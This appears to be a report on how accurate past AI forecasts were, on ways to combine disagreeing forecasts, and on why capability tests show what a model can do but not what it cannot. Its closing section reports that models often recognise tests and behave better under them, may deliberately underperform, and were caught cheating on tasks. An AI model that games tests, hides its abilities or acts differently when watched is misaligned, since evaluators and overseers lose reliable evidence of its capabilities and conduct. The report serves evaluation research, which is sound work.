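The largest recorded error concerns mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. This was slightly later than the 2023 survey's estimate. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in that survey expected this to take 27 years, until about 2050, and thought even theorems good enough for a top journal were 22 years away. The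 Navier–Stokes solution came less than two years after the later survey, and the Riemann proof two months after that.

Forecasters were only slightly closer by the summer of 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Todd, who was on the panel, gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

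Panellists with low forecasts often relied on history. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another in the 28 months to the end of 2027 is about 9%. That is a sensible starting point if the people and methods stay the same, but the question was whether AI would change them. Others argued that olympiad medals and benchmark scores were a poor guide, because those problems can be solved with known techniques and a Millennium problem needs new ideas. Todd had expected a similar gap, but it turned out to be small, or at least quick to cross.

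Some low forecasts may reflect the prize's rules rather than doubts about AI's mathematical ability. The prize can't be awarded until at least two years after a solution is published, and several panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof might not qualify, because Alpöge guided it for months.

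### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The longest comparison between experts and superforecasters began in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters, to forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says the forecasting took place in four stages over four months. Participants worked in teams, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. The incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

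By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
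| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts were less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was almost twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high. Because the experts expected faster progress in both fields, their better AI scores may reflect a general optimism about their own subjects as well as knowledge.

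Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

The tournament also tested whether argument would bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

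The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views of the long-term risks, so trusting whoever has the better record would do little to settle the dispute.

### AI 2027 compared with events

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it makes many numerical predictions. The project measures the pace of actual events relative to the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event predicted for April 2027, 24 months after publication, would take 32 months and happen in December 2027.

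In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that AI progress was moving at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% to 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Todd considers AI 2027, which seemed extreme when it came out, one of the most accurate forecasts anyone made.

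The scenario's clearest miss on a benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, where it had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. The scenario also had China concentrating its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how widely Americans would come to see technology as the country's most important problem.

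The scenario underestimated the leading company's annualised revenue for September 2026, projecting $38 billion when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. In February, they had graded the scenario's predictions on the same measure as too fast. Both results can be right, since the February one covers 2025 and the November one covers the autumn of 2026. But the November result is based on a single company and an estimate that METR thought could be far from the true value.

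The grade also applies only to the scenario. *AI 2027* described the course its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts at the time. If events continue at 75% of the scenario's pace, they could still arrive sooner than some of those medians.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Several prominent predictions of AI progress were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct forecast was of an olympiad gold medal. The site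 selects the most prominent predictions, so its success rate of one in five may not be typical.

These misses also vary greatly in size. Radiologists were still at work five years after Hinton's date. Amodei's prediction came much closer, at least inside his own company, where Claude's share of the code had passed 80% by May 2026. As a rough correction, Todd suggests reading "in six months" from company leaders as "in six to 18 months".

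Whether the forecast about agents came true depends on what counts as joining the workforce. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general assistants, which book trips or order food, struggled to win users in 2025. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September, within months of its release. *AI 2027* had predicted roughly this split.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". The small effect is consistent with the surprise about revenue, because $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of the world's output. But it is weak evidence about who is right on the economy's longer course, because a small effect in 2026 fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and the early stages of *AI 2027*.

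### What the record implies for AGI dates

Moving every AGI date earlier because of the recent errors could be misleading. In the mathematics forecast, researchers expected a wait of about 30 years, and the first solution took 21 months, or 6% of that. Shortening the wait until the LEAP experts' AGI date of 2050 by the same proportion would put AGI in late 2027. But mathematics is the most extreme case in the record, and its answers are unusually easy to check.

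Long-range forecasts can also, so far, only be proved too slow, because the dates they predicted have not arrived. The researchers who said 2054 could be proved too slow in 2026, but not too fast before 2054. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected it to be 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new home. If it takes 40 years, their mistake will not show until 2040. Counting the long-range forecasts that have already failed therefore exaggerates how often such forecasts are too slow. Forecasts for a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2025, largely avoid this problem, and their record is more mixed.

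People who forecast benchmarks accurately can still be wrong about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers at everything by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that forecasters, such as Lifland and Ege Erdil, can agree about scores but disagree about what they mean. Simon and Minsky had also seen machines succeed at tasks that seemed to require intelligence, and assumed that machines would soon manage the rest.

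All four of the tournament's AI outcomes happened because language models improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. On any single question, the experts' probability was only two to four times the superforecasters'. Multiplying each group's probabilities across the four questions would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures, which would be strong evidence for the experts, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were unrelated. Most of the misses since then also reflect this faster improvement, so they aren't independent either. If progress slowed, many forecasts that now look too cautious would start to look right at the same time.

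Most of the people who graded the forecasts had also made forecasts themselves. Todd graded his own and had publicly argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped write Epoch AI's review. They have all published their misses, and the main results agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, so bias is unlikely to have reversed the overall finding, though it could have affected which forecasts they chose to grade. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and note that the field has too few settled forecasts to tell whose probabilities to trust.

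More of the tournament's questions have a 2030 deadline. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert gave it 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

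## Combining forecasts that disagree

The record does not show whose AGI forecast to trust, but an official planning for the next decade may still need a probability. An analyst can combine several forecasts into one, after checking that they refer to the same event and date. The method of combining them matters most when the forecasts are far apart, for example if one forecaster gives a 5% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2035 and another gives 50%.

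### Averaging probabilities or odds

The simplest method is to average the two probabilities, 5% and 50%, which gives 27.5%. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so 5% corresponds to odds of 1/19 and 50% to odds of 1. The geometric mean of these two odds is the square root of their product, √(1/19 × 1) ≈ 0.229. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.229 / 1.229, or about 19%.

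The geometric mean is much more sensitive to probabilities close to zero than the average is. If the first forecaster said 0.5% instead of 5%, the average would fall only to about 25%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 7%. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has strong evidence but harmful if the figure is careless. Averaging can also give very bad results. A commenter on the post *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagined ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. If nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the average is about one in 100.

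The post argues for taking the arithmetic mean when one forecaster or model is roughly right and the analyst can't tell which. If the 5% forecast rests on the assumption that current methods will hit a limit, the 50% forecast rests on the assumption that they won't, and the analyst thinks the two assumptions equally likely, the combined forecast has to be 27.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when people with more information tend to give more extreme forecasts. Another commenter simulated forecasters who all watched the same changing signal but stopped at different times, and found that the geometric mean did better. Much of the disagreement about AGI comes from incompatible views of how AI will develop, which favours the arithmetic mean.

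The choice between averaging forecasts and taking their geometric mean also depends on which errors matter most. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) matched each pooling rule to a way of scoring forecasts. Averaging matches the quadratic score, which penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome and so hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.1%. The logarithmic score treats those two forecasts as very different, and its matching rule is the geometric mean. Under its matching score, each rule gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking a forecaster at random.

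Averaged probabilities also add up to 100%, while the geometric mean of the odds can give probabilities that don't. Suppose three experts consider whether AGI will arrive before 2035, between 2035 and 2060, or after 2060 if at all. Each gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The analyst can rescale these figures to total 100%, but then the probability of AGI before 2035 depends on whether the experts gave separate probabilities for the two later outcomes.

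In tests on questions with known answers, simple averaging tends to do slightly worse than other ways of combining forecasts. *Kairosis* (2024) compared methods on 650 questions and found that the average did worse than the median on all four measures of accuracy. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) also found that the median generally did better. The differences can be tiny. When *ForecastBench* (2024) pooled forecasts from three AI models, the average squared error was 0.194 for the geometric mean and 0.197 for the median, with margins of error of 0.023 and 0.024. These results are of limited help in combining just two forecasts, such as 5% and 50%, because the median of two numbers is the same as their average.

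Averaging experts' dates is riskier than averaging their probabilities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging experts' percentiles "a very common and rather severe mistake". If one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2047 and 2061, averaging the start dates and the end dates gives 2037 to 2046, a period that both experts think unlikely. Averaging the probabilities for each year instead keeps both experts' periods in the forecast.

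In a real example from Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their median estimates averaged 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Across 570 such questions, averaging the medians typically produced errors 46% larger than combining the full distributions with equal weights.

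### Forecasters who share evidence

Both pooling rules give an answer between the two forecasts, which can be wrong if the forecasters know different things. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with two people who start at 50% and each see a coin flip that raises their probability to two thirds. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability should also be two thirds. If they saw different flips, each flip doubles the odds, so the combined odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.

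When the evidence is independent, the calculation is:

combined odds = starting odds × (odds₁ ÷ starting odds) × (odds₂ ÷ starting odds)

The starting odds are the odds both people would have given before seeing their own evidence. For forecasts of 5% and 50%, a starting probability of 10% gives a combined probability of 32%, while one of 30% gives 11%. Forecasters have no agreed starting probability for AGI, so the combined probability would depend heavily on a guess even if their evidence were independent.

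Some analysts account for forecasters' separate evidence by extremizing, or pushing the pooled forecast further away from 50%. For example, raising the odds of 0.229 to the power of 1.5 lowers the forecast from 19% to 10%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model of partly shared information, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. The right direction also depends on the starting probability. If everyone started at 10% and new evidence raised their forecasts to 19%, the analyst should push the pooled forecast up.

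In AI forecasting, the greater danger is counting the same evidence several times. Suppose ten forecasters start at 50%, read the same report and move to 60%. The report multiplied each forecaster's odds by 1.5, and because they all used the same report, the combined forecast should also be 60%. Treating the forecasts as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times and gives 98%.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how the same evidence can be counted more than once. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all moved their dates earlier, largely because of METR's report on Anthropic. In the spring, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had also moved by similar amounts on largely the same evidence. The forecasters read each other's work, and Kokotajlo had set one parameter partly in deference to colleagues. Someone who updates on METR's report, then on these forecasters' new dates, and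 then on the change in Metaculus's forecast may be counting the report three times. Tadepalli subtitled his reply to the November forecasts "people are updating too quickly".

A large crowd does not solve this problem. If every pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* of them is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 2,000 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent forecasters, or five if the correlation is 0.2. An analyst may therefore learn more from one person who uses a different method than from another hundred who have read the same reports. It also helps to collect forecasts before people discuss them, and to give forecasters who rely on the same model a single shared weight.

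### Weighting forecasters by their record

If some experts are better than others, an analyst can give the better ones more weight. The most thoroughly tested way to do this is the classical model of structured expert judgment, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in the 1980s. As *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains, experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from their field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst does or will later. For each quantity, experts typically give a median and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

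The analyst then gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing errors as bad as the expert's if the stated ranges were right. On ten questions, for example, about one answer should fall outside the 90% ranges. The chance of seven or more doing so is about nine in a million, so an expert who misses seven gets a score close to zero. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well just by giving ranges wide enough to include almost anything. The weight is proportional to the product:

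weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information

Most versions also give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, which is a good reason to test experts. Cooke and colleagues later examined 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the questions in each study and tested the weights on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, mainly because they produced narrower ranges, though their statistical accuracy was slightly lower.

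These results may overstate how well the method works. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticised an early comparison for testing the weights on the questions used to set them, and for judging the results by the same formula that had produced the weights. The 49-study test avoids the first problem but not the second. In a simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), weighting with an optimised cutoff gave almost all the weight to one or two of eight experts, and performed little or no better than equal weighting on new questions. Weighting without the cutoff reduced the error score by 13% to 19%. An analyst with few calibration questions should therefore adjust the weights moderately rather than rely on a single expert.

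Good calibration questions are hard to find for AGI. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends using many questions, preferably about things that have not happened yet. An analyst could easily write dozens about benchmark scores and company revenue, but people can predict those well and still disagree about AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on AGI itself. The answers would also not be independent, since many depend on how fast language models improve.

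Even a relevant track record only weakly predicts the accuracy of a single forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found a correlation of only about 0.13 in tournament data between forecasters' past accuracy and the accuracy of any one later forecast. Giving more weight to forecasters with better records therefore helps over many questions, but does little for a single question about AGI. Weighting experts and superforecasters differently as groups would hardly change the result either, since the two groups were about equally accurate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

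Researchers who assess AI risks have so far used calibration mostly to train experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises and has superforecasters question their reasoning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes checking experts' estimates against real outcomes as an unresolved challenge. Because suitable experts are scarce and expensive, some participants wanted to test AI models as substitutes. But models trained on much the same text probably make similar errors, so a panel of them would add less information than the same number of independent forecasters.

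### Mixtures of models and the chance that none is right

Analysts can combine models in much the same way as people. In a mixture, each model's weight is the probability that it is roughly right, and one more weight covers the possibility that none of them is:

P(AGI by year *t*) = *w*₁P₁(*t*) + *w*₂P₂(*t*) + … + *w*₀P₀(*t*)

The weights add up to 1. P₀ is the forecast if every model is wrong. It has to come from judgement and should usually be more spread out than the others.

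The AI Futures Project's August forecasts show how much this allowance matters. Each author weighted the versions of the model based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue, and then adjusted the result. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Lifland and colleagues report that he thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

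Halstead did not describe this as a mixture, but one would give the same result. He could have put 75% on the model and 25% on an alternative that gives a 30% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2035:

- by 2030: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%
- by 2035: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

The effect on the late tail is much larger. The model's forecast reaches 90% soon after January 2035, but Halstead's adjusted forecast does not reach it until January 2050. The table shows the August forecasts after each author's adjustments.

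| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians are about two years apart, but their 90th-percentile dates differ by 40 years. Lifland shifted his forecast to later dates to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of data, while Kokotajlo largely accepted the model's output.

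Allowing for unknown flaws in a model often makes forecasts later, but the next surprise, METR's November report, implied a speed-up that was very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's version of the model. The forecast for "none of these models is right" should therefore include faster progress as well as slower.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives one probability of AGI if a named event happens and another if it does not. It shows in advance how much the outcome should change someone's mind. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own. Suppose an analyst starts from the average of 27.5% for AGI by the end of 2035, and will check at the end of 2027 whether AI can do this.

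The analyst needs two more probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance of seeing the indicator if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 50% chance if it won't. Bayes' rule then says:

new odds = old odds × P(indicator if AGI by 2035) ÷ P(indicator if no AGI by 2035)

The old odds of AGI by 2035 are 0.275 / 0.725, or about 0.38. If the indicator appears, the analyst multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, which gives odds of 0.68 and a probability of about 41%. If it does not appear, the multiplier is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability falls to about 7%. The indicator's absence would be stronger evidence than its appearance, because it has a 50% chance of appearing even without AGI by 2035.

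Averaging forecasts before updating on new evidence can give a different answer from averaging them afterwards. Suppose the two original forecasters both multiply their odds by 1.8 after seeing the indicator. The 5% becomes about 9% and the 50% becomes about 64%, which average to 36%. Averaging first and then updating gives 41%. The results differ because the indicator was more likely on the second forecaster's view, so the analyst should now give that forecaster a weight of about 57% instead of 50%. With the new weights, the average of the updated forecasts is also 41%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 29% in either order without any change in the weights. Getting the same result in either order is called external Bayesianity.

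Sarma and colleagues also want conditional forecasts about policy, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular decision would change that chance. Such forecasts need separate questions, because a policy can make an indicator less informative. For example, models' success on multi-week software projects may be good evidence of general progress, but it would be weaker evidence if a government paid companies to train models specifically for those projects.

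### Reporting a range

An analyst who thinks any single number would be arbitrary can report an imprecise probability, such as 5% to 50%. This is the range of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out, not a confidence interval for a date. It shows the analyst's imprecision, whereas the midpoint, 27.5%, could equally describe two forecasters who agree exactly. The analyst can update the range by applying Bayes' rule to both ends. In the example, it becomes 9% to 64% if the indicator appears and 1% to 17% if it does not. The first range is wider than the original, so more evidence does not always reduce imprecision.

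The main objection is that a range may not settle a decision. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of damage if AGI arrives by 2035 and would be useless otherwise. If only the expected cost matters, the safeguard is worth buying at $2 million, because the chance of AGI is above 2% throughout the range, and not worth buying at $60 million. At $20 million it is worth buying only if the chance is above 20%, and the range extends both above and below 20%. The average of the forecasts, 27.5%, is high enough to justify buying, but their geometric mean, about 19%, is not, so whoever chooses the pooling rule would in effect make the decision. The analyst can tell the official that the decision depends on whether the probability is above 20%, but the official then needs either better evidence or a decision rule that does not require a single probability.

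## Why tests show what a model can do but not what it cannot

Officials who want better evidence usually start by testing existing models. If a model breaks into a test network on its own, it has that ability, and later failures don't change this. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had bad luck, poor tools or too little computing time. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability, but they seldom show that it lacks one. This is a problem for officials and developers, who often need to know that a model can't do something dangerous.

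A success can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have cheated or seen the answer in training, and test tasks are often simpler than the real work they represent.

### How much repeated failure rules out

Models give different answers on different attempts, so a model can fail many times at something it occasionally gets right. If it succeeds at a rate *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that *n* failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

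highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

A model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 6%, and much lower rates matter if someone can keep trying. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row, but an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

If a test of *n* requests produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to public collections of harmful requests, which testers use to see whether a model will misbehave. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 requests could still have a true failure rate as high as one in 174. The largest collection in the review has 2,100 requests, and a clean result on it allows a rate of up to one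 in 701. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would pass a 313-request test 73% of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 requests to bring that below 5%. These tests measure what a model will do rather than what it can do, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of capability.

A model that rarely succeeds at a task is more useful to someone who can tell when it has succeeded. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, so one success in 50 may be enough. But someone with 50 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them correct, may have no safe way to find out which one it is.

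The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the situation the tester cares about. Fifty failures at one task are good evidence about that task but weak evidence about others of similar difficulty, since models often fail one task every time and succeed every time at another of the same length. Repeating a test can't correct for a set-up that holds the model back on every attempt.

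### Better tools and more computing time

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Any of these can raise a model's results after the official test is over, and people other than the testers may find the improvement.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the effect of computing time by varying the token budget, which is the total amount of text a model may read and write while working on a task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so this increase of 2.8 doublings equals about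 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is rough because, as of May, the longest task in the set took experts only 12 hours.

If a test's token budget is too small, the longest tasks are the first that a capable model will fail, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI found that a one-minute task takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

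The token budget also affects estimates of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend in AISI's time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing every new model with the same small budget can therefore underestimate both the best model's ability and the rate of improvement. The newest model also isn't always the right one to test, because newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

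Extra computing time does not help on every kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models between ten and 1,000 times the usual token budget on five benchmarks. The models kept improving well past the usual budget on very hard mathematics, expert-written questions and command-line tasks. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, AISI found that every model levelled off within the usual budget.

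Each model in the study could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version of the experiment, the model learned after each answer whether that answer was correct, and in the other it did not. A hacker gets similar feedback from the target system, so a score with feedback may be realistic for cyberattacks. But a patient who asks a medical question can't tell the model which guess is correct, so a score with feedback would overstate the model's usefulness to that patient.

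McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits or poor handling of long conversations can stop results from improving with more tokens, even when the model has not reached the limit of its ability. They also deliberately kept their methods simple, so a determined expert might get better results.

When results have not levelled off, further gains soon require much larger token budgets. AISI found in earlier cybersecurity tests that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds three points, raising a score from 50% to 65% takes 32 times as many tokens, and reaching 80% would take about 1,000 times the original budget.

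The model itself may change while its name stays the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A negative result for the earlier version would have become outdated before the public heard of a new model.

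### When models solve the hardest tasks

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them or shows how much more they could do. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. Two models with nearly equal scores could differ greatly in ability.

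METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. It has no maximum score, so saturation makes it less precise rather than capping it. METR needs failures on long tasks to estimate the horizon. If a model solves almost every task, horizons of 15 and 50 hours may fit the results about equally well.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is why the confidence interval around METR's 12-hour estimate was so wide. Lee gives its upper end as 66 hours, while some other accounts put it at 60. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours from about 14.5, the figure before METR corrected a statistical error in early March.

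Claude Mythos Preview went further past the range of the test. METR estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. When METR added the model to its website on 8 May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

AISI had the same problem. Only six tasks in its main cybersecurity set took experts eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the limit. AISI explained in May that without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon. It kept the limit for its time-horizon estimates partly so that it could still compare models, even though this understated what they could do.

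The longer tasks that METR added in November let it measure newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Faisal. But Kinniment and colleagues warned in the title of METR's update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates of how long people would take, which makes them less certain.

### How METR's assumptions affect its estimates

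In a note published in March 2026, METR tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on the way it analysed the data. In one check, it counted all tasks that take people less than 15 minutes as successes, although Opus 4.6 had failed a few of them. This improved the model's record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Under METR's formula, a strong model is extremely unlikely to fail such short tasks, so the few failures had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

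Other changes had larger effects:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| No recorded task length above 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
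| Private tasks only, with the correction for task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR corrected for errors in task lengths because people's times vary so much. It calculated that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. A task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours, or 160. The tasks that appear longest are especially likely to have recorded lengths that are too high, because many of them rank at the top due to such errors.

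The correction is uncertain. METR added artificial errors to the data, watched how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to data with no errors. For leading models, it could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60%.

Almost all these changes reduced the estimate but left it inside the original interval. The lowest figure in the table is a little under half the standard one, a difference of about five months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Opus 4.6 certainly completed particular long tasks, but METR's figure for the typical task it can complete could be too high, so a time horizon is not a lower bound on ability in the way that a solved task is.

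The changes reveal much less about how high the horizon could be. None of METR's tasks took people more than 30 hours, so a better formula could not show where the model would start to fail on longer ones. METR considered the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis, and that choice alone often doubles or halves a model's result.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers usually assume that the model is trying to succeed, but that assumption has become less safe. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, states that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also describe models showing signs of recognising a test. METR adds that capable models may hold back on tests of ability.

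A model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can, and evidence that models behave better in tests of conduct does not show that they hide dangerous skills. But a model that recognised a test and had some reason to fail it could produce the same result as a safe model.

Testers look for strategic underperformance mainly by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how another AI system reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be doing this. It also found many cases of cheating, which would have made the model look more capable than it was. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

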